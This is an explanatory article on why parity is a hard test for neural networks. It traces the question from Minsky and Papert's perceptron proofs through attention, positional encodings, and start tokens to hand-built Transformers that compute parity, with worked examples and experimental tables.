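# Parity and other symmetric functions as tests of neural sequence models, and why studies disagree on whether Transformers can learn them

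## What is parity, and why is it used to test sequence models?

Parity is the function that returns 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. For two bits it is the exclusive-or (XOR), and for n bits it is the XOR of all of them, x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ, which equals their sum modulo 2. Engineers use parity to detect transmission errors because a single corrupted bit always changes it. Neural network researchers are interested in it for a similar reason, since it is about the simplest function in which every input bit always affects the output. Some studies report that trained Transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, score zero on parity, while others report that they learn it.

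A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", solves the problem. It starts in "even", reads the string from left to right, switches state on every 1 and keeps its state on every 0. On the string 1011, the first 1 moves the machine to "odd", the 0 leaves it there, the next 1 returns it to "even", and the last 1 moves it to "odd". The output is 1, which is correct because 1011 has three 1s. The machine doesn't store the count, so it needs only one bit of memory however long the string is. Its state after each symbol is the parity of the string so far (here 1, 1, 0, 1). Some experiments ask a model for this running sequence, while others ask only for the last bit. Computer scientists call a set of strings a regular language if a fixed machine of this kind can tell which strings belong to it, which is why much of the literature speaks of "recognizing" the language PARITY, the set of strings with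 an odd number of 1s.

### Symmetric functions

The strings 1011, 0111, 1101 and 1110 all have parity 1, because reordering the bits doesn't change the number of 1s. A function is symmetric, or permutation-invariant, if its value depends only on how many of each symbol the input contains and not on their order. The number of 1s in an n-bit string can be anything from 0 to n, which gives n + 1 possible counts. A symmetric function can assign either 0 or 1 to each count, so there are 2^(n+1) such functions. On four bits, only 32 of the 65,536 possible functions are symmetric.

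Here are three of the 32, with the output for each possible count:

| Number of 1s in the string | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority (more than half are 1s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Count divisible by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the number of 1s in the input increases, majority changes value once, while parity changes at every step, as often as any symmetric function can. The function "the first bit is 1" is not symmetric, because it gives different values for 1011 and 0111, which have the same number of 1s.

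### Why parity makes a hard test

If you see 99 bits of a random 100-bit string, you still have only a one-half chance of guessing its parity, because the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the two values give opposite answers. The same is true of any subset that leaves out at least one bit. With majority, each bit shifts the odds slightly, so a model that looks at only a few bits will do better than chance. But a model can't learn parity gradually by finding one useful bit and then another.

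The argument requires random strings in which 0 and 1 are equally likely. If only one bit in ten is a 1, guessing that a single hidden bit is 0 is right 90% of the time. With twenty hidden bits, the best guess of their parity is right just over half the time, but on short strings an uneven mix of 0s and 1s allows a shortcut. The test therefore depends on how the experimenter samples the strings.

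The sensitivity of a function at a particular string is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all strings of a given length n. For parity, every flip changes the output on every string, so the average is n, the maximum possible. On four bits, parity scores 4, "count divisible by 3" scores 2.5 and majority scores 1.5. The gap between parity and majority widens with length, because majority's average sensitivity grows only on the order of √n, as Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) note in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*. At 101 bits, majority scores about 8 and parity scores 101. They use average sensitivity to work out how many layers a Transformer needs.

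Parity is also popular for practical reasons. Anyone can generate unlimited strings with answers that are certainly correct, and knowledge of the world doesn't help. When a model fails, the experimenter can rule out bad labels and missing facts, which is seldom possible with ordinary language tasks. Researchers also study a variant called k-sparse parity, in which the answer is the parity of k particular bits among n, and the learner is not told which k.

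### Parity before Transformers

Parity became a standard problem for neural networks through the perceptron, a pattern-recognizing machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Each unit in a perceptron's first layer receives some of the input points and outputs 0 or 1. A single output unit then computes a weighted sum of these outputs and returns 1 if the sum passes a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights in this sum. By the 1960s it was well known that the training rule would find suitable weights whenever they existed. Minsky and Papert (1967) observed in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons did not address which patterns have suitable weights. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one first-layer unit receives every input point.

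*Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) gives the short proof in modern notation. Because parity ignores order, you can average the weights over all rearrangements of the input and the machine will still give the right answers. The weighted total then depends only on t, the number of 1s. If no unit looks at more than k points, the total is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. As t goes from 0 to n, parity requires the total to be below the threshold at 0, above it at 1, below it at 2, and so on, so the total must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least n. For two bits and units that look at one point each, the total is a straight line in t, which can't rise above the threshold and then fall back below it.

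Besides a unit connected to every point, the machine needs very large weights. Liu describes a later theorem about machines whose first-stage units each check whether all the points in some set are 1s. If such a machine must separate odd counts from even ones by a fixed margin, the weight on a set of M + 1 points must be at least 2^M in size. For a 20-bit string, that means adding a weight above 500,000 to weights close to 1.

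That theorem comes from *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), the book that made parity famous. Its introduction clarifies what such a result settles by separating the functions a machine could compute under some choice of weights from the size of those weights and the time learning takes. Minsky and Papert give little weight to the guarantee that training eventually succeeds, because a machine with finitely many settings could trivially do as well by trying them all. They care about how much faster the machine learns than it would by exhaustive search.

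In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed that a network with a trainable middle layer of "hidden" units could learn parity on strings of two to eight bits. They trained it with back-propagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. For N bits their network has N hidden units, the fewest this design allows, and Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, write out its weights by hand. Each hidden unit adds up all the bits. The first switches on if the sum is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on up to N. The output unit adds the odd-numbered hidden units, subtracts the even-numbered ones, and returns 1 if the result exceeds one half. For 1011 the hidden units are 1, 1, 1, 0, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the answer is "odd".

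That scheme is an idealized version of what the network learned by itself in training. In one four-bit run, the network learned a mirror image of it, counting 0s instead of 1s, after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible strings.

This episode is consistent with the 1969 book, though people often treat it as a refutation. Every hidden unit in the trained network is connected to every input, as the theorem requires. An undated online comment under Minsky's name makes the general point that back-propagation changes none of the book's theorems, because almost all of them concern whether suitable weights exist.

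Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, found that the time needed to learn parity on n-bit strings grows roughly as 4^n for n from 2 to 8. Fahlman, in *Parity*, an entry in a collection of benchmark problems for neural networks, reports from their results that training took an average of 95 string presentations for two bits, 4,100 for five and 500,000 for eight. Part of this growth is unavoidable if the network has to see every string, since each extra bit doubles the number of strings. But the number of passes through the complete list also roughly doubled with each bit, from 24 at two bits to 1,953 at eight. Fahlman's own faster training method needed only 172 passes at eight bits, but its number of passes also roughly doubled with each bit.

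These networks were trained on every possible string, 256 in the case of eight bits, so "learning parity" meant reproducing a full table of answers. No unseen strings of the same length were left for testing, and longer strings could not be used because a network with eight input units cannot accept a ninth bit.

Parity had also become a central problem in the study of circuits. In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity unless the number of gates grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. The result is relevant to Transformers, which also have a fixed number of layers.

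### The parts of a Transformer

A sequence model handles strings of any length with one set of weights. A recurrent network reads the string in order and updates a state of fixed size, much like the two-state machine that computes parity. The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, processes all positions in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. It has no running state to flip at each 1, so it must compute parity another way.

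A Transformer first turns each symbol, or token, into a vector of d numbers. Bit strings need only two such vectors, one for 0 and one for 1. The model then usually adds a positional encoding, another vector that depends on the token's position in the string. This encoding can be computed from sine and cosine waves of different periods or learned during training. Without some source of information about position, the model would treat a 1 at the start of the string the same as a 1 at the end.

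Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each position produces three vectors by multiplying its own by learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update position j, the model takes the dot product of j's query with the key of every position i and divides by √d, which gives a score sᵢ. It then converts the scores into weights,

weight of position i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)),

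which are all positive and add up to 1. Position j receives the average of all the values under these weights. Most models run several such operations side by side, each with its own matrices, and call them heads.

Attention takes an average rather than a sum, which matters a great deal for parity. If the value at each position is the bit itself and all the scores are equal, the result on 1011 is 0.75, the share of 1s rather than their count. On a 100-bit string, the average is 0.50 with fifty 1s and 0.51 with fifty-one. The correct answer changes from 0 to 1, but the number passed to the rest of the network changes by only 0.01. On a 1,000-bit string, one more 1 changes it by only 0.001.

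A start token, a fixed extra symbol placed before the string and often written BOS or CLS, helps to recover the count. With a start token, 1011 has five positions, so equal weights give 3/5 as the share of 1s and 1/5 as the share of start tokens. Dividing the first share by the second gives the count, 3.

A causal mask limits each position to itself and earlier positions, so position j averages over only positions 1 to j. Models that generate text one token at a time need this mask because the later tokens don't exist yet. Chiang and Cholak use no mask, so they can read the answer off the start token, which can attend to the whole string. Under a causal mask, the start token can attend only to itself, and the model has to give its answer at the last position.

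A feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately, follows attention. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Replacing negatives with zero lets the model compute nonlinear functions such as exclusive-or. If t is the sum of two bits, their exclusive-or is max(0, t) − 2·max(0, t − 1), which equals 0, 1, 0 for t = 0, 1, 2. For both attention and the feed-forward layer, the model adds the input vector back to the output to preserve earlier information.

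Layer normalization rescales each vector to a standard size. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where epsilon (ε) is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Chiang and Cholak set ε to 0.00001 in their training runs. The value of ε matters for parity because parity tends to produce very small signals. With ε at zero, normalization turns the vector (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1), so even a very small signal reaches the standard size. With ε = 0.00001, the result is about (0.3, −0.3), and a vector ten times smaller becomes roughly (0.03, −0.03).

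At the end the model converts the vector at the answer position into probabilities, and the more probable answer counts as its output.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Can Transformers do parity?" could mean whether any setting of the weights computes it. A single construction is enough to prove that one does. The construction must use the same weights at every input length, a stricter requirement than for the networks of the 1980s, which had a separate set of weights for each length N.

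The question could also be whether training finds such a setting, given strings of a certain length. Only experiments can answer this, and the answer may well depend on the size of the model, the number of examples and the length of training. There are about a trillion 40-bit strings, so a fair test can use strings the model has not seen in training, unlike in the eight-bit experiments.

Or the question could be about length generalization, which means giving correct answers on strings longer than any in training.

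Chiang and Cholak deserve the credit for distinguishing between a Transformer's ability to recognize a language and its ability to learn it. They built a two-layer Transformer by hand that computes parity, and it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits. They then trained Transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings, but these did not learn parity under any of the many settings they tried. They also treated confidence as a separate property. Without layer normalization, their hand-built model is always right, but on long strings it gives the correct answer a probability only just above one half.

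So training can fail to find weights that compute a function even when such weights provably exist. Length generalization can also fail when a function is easy to learn. Chiang and Cholak also trained Transformers on the function "the first bit is 1", which has an average sensitivity of 1. The models learned it without much trouble, but those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000.

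Parity gives a further reason to expect trouble with longer strings. Training strings of up to 20 bits contain between 0 and 20 ones, so a model can get them all right by learning the correct output for each of those 21 counts. Those outputs are equally consistent with parity and with a symmetric function that matches parity up to 20 ones and returns 0 for any higher count.

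## If order does not matter, can positional information be dropped?

Leaving out positional information works well for some symmetric functions but fails for parity. Like parity, a Transformer with no positional encodings and no causal mask gives the same answer however you shuffle the string, because attention takes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its terms. It fails on parity because averaging also discards the length of the string, and positional information is one way for a Transformer to recover it.

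### The case for leaving positions out

A model that ignores order by construction has much less to learn. On 40-bit strings, it only has to distinguish 41 possible counts of 1s. If it is right on one string with seventeen 1s, it is right on all 89 billion of them. A model with positional encodings has to learn from examples that these strings all have the same answer.

Leaving positions out should also help with longer strings. If the training strings have at most 20 bits and the model learns its position vectors, the vector for position 21 is never trained. Sine and cosine encodings define a vector for position 21, but the rest of the network was never trained on it. Without position vectors, a longer string only contains more of the same input vectors that the network processed in training.

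Some theory suggests the same. Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (*Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, 2024) analyzed a one-block Transformer in the limit of infinite width, where training becomes equivalent to a form of Bayesian inference. In that limit, the target function splits into components, each with a number λ that depends on the architecture and the data. The network learns a component after about σ²/λ examples, where σ² is the amount of noise in training. The λs add up to about 1.

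Shuffling the input turns some components into mixtures of others. Components that mix must share the same λ, so each λ in a family of m components is at most 1/m. On strings of L tokens, family sizes grow as L^k, where k is larger the more the function depends on order. Learning a component therefore takes at least on the order of L^k examples, and k is 0 for a function that ignores order.

Parity ignores order, so this bound is no obstacle to learning it. But a few examples may still not be enough, since λ can be tiny even when k is 0. Lavie and colleagues exactly solve a simplified version of their network, with linear operations in place of the nonlinear ones, and there λ for parity is zero on strings of three or more bits. That network can represent only a linear function of the earlier tokens times a linear function of the last one, but parity is a product of all the bits. If 0 is written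 as +1 and 1 as −1, the product is −1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd.

The result also does not support removing positional encodings, because the network in the analysis has them. The network favors symmetric functions because its position vectors start out random, with the same distribution at every position except the last.

The experimental evidence is more direct. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, trained small Transformers on Shuffle-Dyck. Its strings contain several kinds of brackets, and each kind must balance, but different kinds may overlap, as in ([)]. After each symbol the model had to predict which symbols could legally come next. A string counted as correct only if the model was right at every step, a score known as every-step accuracy. These are the results for two kinds of brackets,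 after training on strings of up to 50 symbols:

| Positional information | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| Mask and absolute encodings (place in the string) | 100.0 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| Mask and relative encodings (distance between symbols) | 100.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 |

Models with only the mask also extended best to longer Boolean expressions and to longer strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

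The way these models count explains why they succeed here and struggle with parity. Suppose an opening bracket contributes +1 and a closing bracket −1, and attention gives equal weight to every symbol so far. The average is then the current nesting depth divided by the number of symbols. In the trained models, Bhattamishra and colleagues found nearly uniform attention weights, and attention outputs that had a correlation of about 0.99 with this ratio. The task depends only on whether the depth is positive, zero or negative, which dividing by the length doesn't change. Parity, however, requires at least the last binary digit of the count itself.

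Shuffle-Dyck is not a symmetric function either, since [] is legal and ][ is not. The causal mask supplies the order information that the task requires. So these scores are evidence that Transformers can compare counts without explicit positional encodings, but the argument depends on a broader claim.

### Averages keep proportions and lose counts

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that a Transformer with no positional information gives the same output for any two strings that contain each symbol in the same proportion. The strings 01 and 0011 are both half 1s, but 01 has one 1 and 0011 has two, so the model must get the parity of at least one of them wrong.

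The argument goes layer by layer. At the start every 0 in the string has the same vector, and so does every 1, because nothing marks where they stand. Choose any position, and let a and b be the exponentials of its attention scores for a 0 and for a 1, and v₀ and v₁ the corresponding values. On 01 the position receives

(a·v₀ + b·v₁) / (a + b).

On 0011 it receives

(2a·v₀ + 2b·v₁) / (2a + 2b),

and the 2s cancel. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, so equal inputs give equal outputs, and the next attention layer starts from the same situation as the first. Extra layers, heads or dimensions change nothing. Hard attention, which looks only at the highest-scoring positions, has the same weakness if tied positions share the weight equally.

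A Transformer without positional information can still compute majority, because majority depends only on proportions. Pérez and colleagues show that such a Transformer can recognize the strings with more a's than b's, which no machine with a fixed number of states can do. It can't recognize the strings with an even number of a's, though two states are enough for that. *NoPE*, by Köcher, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, adds less obvious examples, such as testing whether the share of a's in a string is below 1/√2. Two layers of attention without positions can do this by squaring the share and comparing it with one half.

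Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, trace the difficulty to the same normalization, which makes attention weights add up to 1 whatever the length of the string. They prove that a Transformer with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask can't count the tokens in its input. They also point out that a mask or an encoding can supply the missing information about length but breaks the built-in symmetry, so the model has to learn from data that order is irrelevant, and the number of orderings grows factorially with the length of the string.

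### A causal mask is not enough

Under a causal mask, the cancellation no longer works. In 0011, the first 1 averages over 0, 0, 1 and the second over 0, 0, 1, 1, so two positions with the same symbol can end up with different vectors. The mask therefore provides some positional information. This is enough for Shuffle-Dyck, but Bhattamishra and colleagues give a short proof that it is not enough for parity.

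Without positional information, every position in a string of only 1s starts with the same vector. Attention at each position then averages identical values, which gives the same result regardless of how many there are or how they are weighted. All positions therefore hold the same vector after every layer. The model gives the same output at every position, but the correct running parity alternates between odd and even, so a network of any size fails by the second bit.

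Under every-step accuracy, this limitation affects more than the one string of each length that consists entirely of 1s. Any string that begins with 11 requires different answers at its first two positions, but the model gives the same answer at both. It therefore fails on every such string, which is a quarter of random strings.

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the all-one-symbol case directly with the language (aa)*, the strings made of an even number of a's and nothing else. They also tried (aaaa)*, where the number of a's must be a multiple of four. For both languages they trained on strings of up to 500 symbols and tested on strings of up to 600:

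| Positional information | (aa)*, trained lengths | (aa)*, longer | (aaaa)*, trained lengths | (aaaa)*, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard absolute encodings | 1.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Relative encodings | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| cos(nπ) at position n | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Learned position vectors | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The first row agrees with the proof. The encoding cos(nπ) is −1 at odd positions and +1 at even ones. In a string of only a's, the number of a's so far equals the position, so this encoding already gives the answer for (aa)*. It fails on (aaaa)* because it is the same at positions 2 and 4, where the answers differ. The learned vectors for (aa)* came to resemble cos(nπ) after training, which means the model learned the alternating pattern without being given it. But the learned table ends at the length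 of the longest training string, so the model has no trained vector for position 502.

These models had no residual connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input back to its output. Bhattamishra and colleagues left them out so that a model could not pass its position vector straight through and memorize which positions are even. When they put the shortcuts back, models with positional encodings scored 100 on (aa)* at trained lengths and 0 on longer strings. The columns for trained lengths are weak evidence because each language has only one string of each length and the training set contained all of them up to 500. A model that memorized them would score as well as one that learned the rule. Only results on longer strings can distinguish the two, and there only cos(nπ) on (aa)* succeeds.

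Success on (aa)* does not imply success on parity, because position no longer equals the number of 1s once a string contains 0s. For example, the last bit of 1011 is at an even position, but the string contains three 1s.

Evidence on parity itself, with and without encodings, is thin. In the experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues, models with only the mask scored 22.0 on parity at trained lengths against 68.7 with encodings, and both scored 0 on longer strings. Two other symmetric languages in the same study show a similar pattern:

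- For strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the score at trained lengths was 4.9 without encodings and 29.3 with them.
- For strings in which the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is divisible by three, it was 9.1 without encodings and 88.8 with them.

Again every score on longer strings was 0, so dropping positional information gave no advantage there. The results on trained lengths are the reverse of what the symmetry argument predicts. The models were small, with vectors of at most 32 numbers, so the scores may understate what either design can do. But the proof about strings of 1s holds for networks of any size, and it would still allow a score of about 75 on random strings, far above 22.0.

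### What a start token repairs

A start token supplies the missing length, because the share of 1s divided by the share of start tokens gives the number of 1s. For 01, the shares are 1/3 and 1/3, so the ratio is 1. For 0011, they are 2/5 and 1/5, so the ratio is 2, which distinguishes the two strings.

A start token also lets a model tell positions apart in strings of only 1s. Under a causal mask, the share of start tokens after one, two and three 1s is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so no two positions receive the same average. Without a mask, the start token has the further advantage of preserving the symmetry, since shuffling the bits after it doesn't change the result. The trade-off that Barbero and colleagues describe applies mainly to models that generate text, which need the mask anyway.

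The network doesn't have to carry out the division. To test whether a string has at least k 1s, it can compute

(share of 1s) − k × (share of start tokens)

and check whether the result is at least zero. For 0011 this gives 1/5 when k is 1, 0 when k is 2 and −1/5 when k is 3, so the string passes the first two tests and fails the third. Each test is one weighted sum, which a feed-forward layer computes easily. A fixed threshold such as "at least five 1s" needs only one of them.

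A network that computes parity this way needs a test for every count up to the maximum length. The 1986 network of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, for example, has one hidden unit per bit. A Transformer has a fixed number of units but must handle strings of any length. The output of fixed-size feed-forward layers can rise and fall only a limited number of times as the count increases, whereas parity rises or falls at every step. A start token gives the model the count, but the model must still convert it to "odd" or "even".

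Numerical precision also sets a practical limit. In a string of n 1s behind a start token, the share of 1s is n/(n + 1). Adding one more 1 raises it by about 0.0004 when n is 50 and by about a millionth when n is 1,000. Barbero and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google. They asked the model to count the 1s in a run of 1s, repeated the prompt with one more 1, and compared the final-layer vectors. At around 50 digits, the difference was already close to the smallest that the model's number format can register. Gemma does have positional information, but their theorem on this collapse assumes that such information fades with distance. Under that assumption, the vectors for the two prompts grow arbitrarily close as the run gets longer.

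### What a model without positions can compute

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) studies Transformers with no positional encodings and no causal mask, only a marker token at the end of the string. Without a mask, the marker's position makes no difference. The paper proves that these models can test any combination of polynomial inequalities in the symbol counts, and calls such properties semialgebraic.

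For example, let x be the number of 1s, y the number of 0s and n = x + y, and suppose the model must decide whether x² is greater than y.

1. The first attention layer averages over all n + 1 positions and gives every position the shares x/(n + 1) and y/(n + 1).
2. A feed-forward layer keeps the value x/(n + 1) at positions that hold a 1 and sets it to zero everywhere else. It can do this with the formula max(0, v − (1 − u)), where v is the value and u is 1 at the positions to keep and 0 at the others.
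3. The second attention layer averages again. Exactly x positions kept the value, so the result is x²/(n + 1)².
4. In parallel, the model keeps y/(n + 1) only at the marker, and the average is y/(n + 1)².
5. The difference is (x² − y)/(n + 1)², which is positive exactly when x² is greater than y.

The marker puts both terms over the same denominator, so the unknown length affects the size of the result but not its sign. Each additional attention layer raises the degree of the polynomial by one.

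Transformers can learn to solve problems of this type without positional encodings. Sälzer and colleagues trained such models to decide whether the number of b's in a string is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. They used 500,000 strings of up to 500 letters, half of which met this condition, so guessing would score 50%. The models reached 99% accuracy on new strings of up to 500 letters and between 94% and 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters.

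The symmetry argument seems to hold here, but without a matching run with positional encodings, it is unclear how much of the success comes from leaving them out. The test on longer strings is also easier than it looks for k = 5, because the answer changes between three and four a's at every length from 247 to 1,028, a rule the longer training strings already follow. For k = 1, the answer changes at half the string's length, which is a fixed proportion. In all five tasks, the answer changes only once as the number of a's increases at a given length.

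The same framework excludes parity, at least for average hard attention, in which the positions with the highest score share the weight equally. Sälzer and colleagues prove that without positional encodings these models compute exactly the semialgebraic properties. All positions with the same symbol hold the same vector in every layer, so there are only finitely many combinations of which symbols score highest and which feed-forward units are active. For each combination, every number in the network is a ratio of polynomials in the symbol counts, so the final decision depends only on polynomial inequalities in those counts.

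Strings of k 1s and no 0s show that parity is not of this form. Every polynomial in k keeps the same sign beyond its last root, so a finite combination of polynomial inequalities gives the same answer for all large enough k, whereas parity keeps alternating. The argument is similar to the proof about perceptrons, in which a polynomial of limited degree could not cross the threshold often enough.

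Köcher and colleagues conclude that Transformers with average hard attention need positional encodings to compute parity. Yet these models are otherwise powerful without them. Even with just two attention layers, they can express conditions so complex that no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether it accepts any string.

The impossibility result applies only to a single model that must work at all lengths. For strings of at most 40 bits, there are finitely many possible counts of 1s, so one attention layer followed by enough threshold tests can compute parity. The proof also relies on every quantity being a ratio of polynomials. Soft attention weights contain exponentials of the scores, so the proof does not carry over to them directly. A positional encoding can add a quantity that keeps oscillating however long the string gets, such as cos(iπ) at position i. Chiang and Cholak's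 hand-built Transformer uses this encoding.

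## Can any Transformer compute parity exactly?

Several hand-built Transformers compute parity exactly for strings of any length, and the smallest have two layers. No one-layer Transformer can do this. The earliest theorems on the question were negative and still hold, but they either apply to a simplified kind of attention or limit only how confident a model can be.

### Hard attention

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no Transformer with unique hard attention can compute parity. In this kind of attention, each position copies the vector of the single position with the highest score, or the leftmost such position if there is a tie. The result holds for any number of layers and heads that doesn't grow with the string's length, and for any function applied at each position. Hahn considered hard attention a relevant model of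 real networks because studies had found that attention in trained Transformers often concentrates on one or a few positions.

The proof adapts a method from circuit theory, which is to fix some bits of the string in advance. For a head at one position, given the symbol there, the score for any other position depends only on the symbol at that other position. You can therefore find the position and symbol with the highest possible score and fix that bit to that symbol. The head then copies from that position whatever the other bits are.

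A string of n bits has n positions with several heads each, so fixing bits to restrict one head at a time could use up all the bits. Hahn shows that fixing a small random share of the bits restricts every head at once with nonzero probability, so at least one such choice exists. Each head in the first layer then depends on only a bounded number of bits. Repeating the argument removes the layers one by one. At the end, perhaps a tenth of the bits are fixed, and the output depends on at most c of the others, where c is the same for every length. On a long enough string, some free bit therefore has no effect on the output, even though flipping it changes the parity.

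The method fails for functions whose value a few bits can determine. For example, a single 0 shows that a string is not all 1s, and a unique hard attention head can detect a 0 by scoring 0s higher than 1s.

In *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) reached the same conclusion with a more general proof. They showed that every language a unique hard attention Transformer can recognize belongs to AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many connections. Each unique hard attention head copies from a single position, so after a fixed number of layers each vector depends only on a fixed number of input symbols and their positions. There are therefore only polynomially many possible vectors, and a circuit can label each one with a number of bits proportional to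 log n, where n is the input length. Any function of so few bits needs only polynomially many gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that parity lies outside AC⁰, so these Transformers cannot recognize it.

The result does not cover average hard attention, in which tied positions share the weight equally. Hao and colleagues note that such models can compute majority, which is also outside AC⁰. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) proved that, with positional encodings, these models can also compute parity and every other symmetric function of bits.

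Two layers are enough to compute parity. Suppose position 0 holds a start token and n is the number of positions including it. In the first layer all attention scores are equal, so every position receives k/n, where k is the number of 1s. In the second layer, position i gets the score 2i·(k/n) − i²/n, which a query and a key can produce if the encoding supplies 2i and i²/n. This score is highest at i = k. For the input 101, with n = 4 and k = 2, the scores at positions 0 to 3 are 0, 0.75, 1 and 0.75. The model copies the label that the encoding stores at position 2, which for parity is "even".

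Unique hard attention can't do the first of these steps because it can't compute the average. The trick of finding position k and reading a label there also works in soft attention.

### Why soft attention loses confidence

Soft attention spreads its weight over all positions. If every attention score lies between −B and B, no position in a string of length n can receive a weight above e^(2B)/n. Hahn used this bound to prove that changing one input symbol changes the vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n, or O(1/n). The constant depends on the network's weights but not on n.

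Extra layers don't help. After the first layer, the position with the changed symbol may have a very different vector, but it still gets a weight of only about 1/n in the next layer. The other positions get most of the weight, but their vectors have changed by only about 1/n. The argument requires every other step of the network to be Lipschitz-continuous, which means that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input.

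Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, yet for long strings the network must give them almost the same probabilities. Hahn expressed the resulting error as cross-entropy, which is based on the probability a model gives the correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0 bits if the model is certain and right, and 1 bit if it gives each answer a probability of one half. In Hahn's setting, a random source emits bits and may stop only when the number of 1s so far is even, and the model must predict the next bit or the end of the string. As the string grows, the model's cross-entropy converges to the chance level, as if it ignored the string.

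This result limits how confident a model can be, but it doesn't rule out perfect accuracy. A model that gives "odd" a probability of 0.5001 on every odd string and 0.4999 on every even one answers every string correctly, though its cross-entropy is barely better than that of always predicting 0.5. Hahn did not claim a limit on accuracy for soft attention, and explained in a footnote why one would be hard to prove. A proof that soft attention cannot evaluate logical formulas without error would also show that two classes of circuits are different, which complexity theorists have long believed but never managed to prove.

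### Two layers that compute parity

Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer Transformer by hand that computes parity exactly. It uses soft attention without a causal mask, vectors of nine numbers, and a start token at position 0. The input vector at position i encodes the symbol there and two positional numbers, i/n and the alternating cos(iπ), where n is the sequence length including the start token.

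Take the string 101, so that n = 4 and k = 2.

1. **Average the bits.** In the first attention layer all scores are equal. Every position receives the share of 1s, k/n = 0.5, and the share of start tokens, 1/n = 0.25.
2. **Mark position k.** The feed-forward layer at position i computes max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1), with every term divided by n. The result is 1/n if i = k and zero at every other position. At position 1 the terms before division are 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. At position 2 they are 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so the marker there is 0.25.
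3. **Read off whether k is odd or even.** In the second attention layer, the start token gathers the markers with two heads. One head gives more weight to odd positions and adds what it finds, while the other gives more weight to even positions and subtracts it.

A constant c sets how strongly the heads favor their positions. With c = 1, a favored position gets the weight 0.440 and any other gets 0.060:

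| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cos(iπ) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Marker after the first layer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight in the "odd" head | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.440 |
| Weight in the "even" head | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.060 |

The final score is 0.25 × 0.060 − 0.25 × 0.440, or about −0.095. The output layer converts it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.095), about 0.476, that the number of 1s is odd. This is below one half, so the network correctly answers "even". The marked position holds a 0, but this doesn't affect the result, because the network uses positions only to measure the number of 1s.

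When n is even, the score is (−1)^(k+1) · 2·tanh(c)/n², which is −2·tanh(1)/16 in this example. For 111, with k = 3, the score is +0.095 and the probability of "odd" is 0.524. When n is odd, the start token attends to one more even position than odd positions, which makes the formula more complicated, but the sign is still correct. For example, 1011 has a score of about +0.075 and a probability of "odd" of 0.519.

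The margin shrinks quickly as strings get longer:

| Positions, including the start token | Size of the score (c = 1) | Probability of "odd" when that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.524 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.504 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.50004 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000015 | 0.5000004 |

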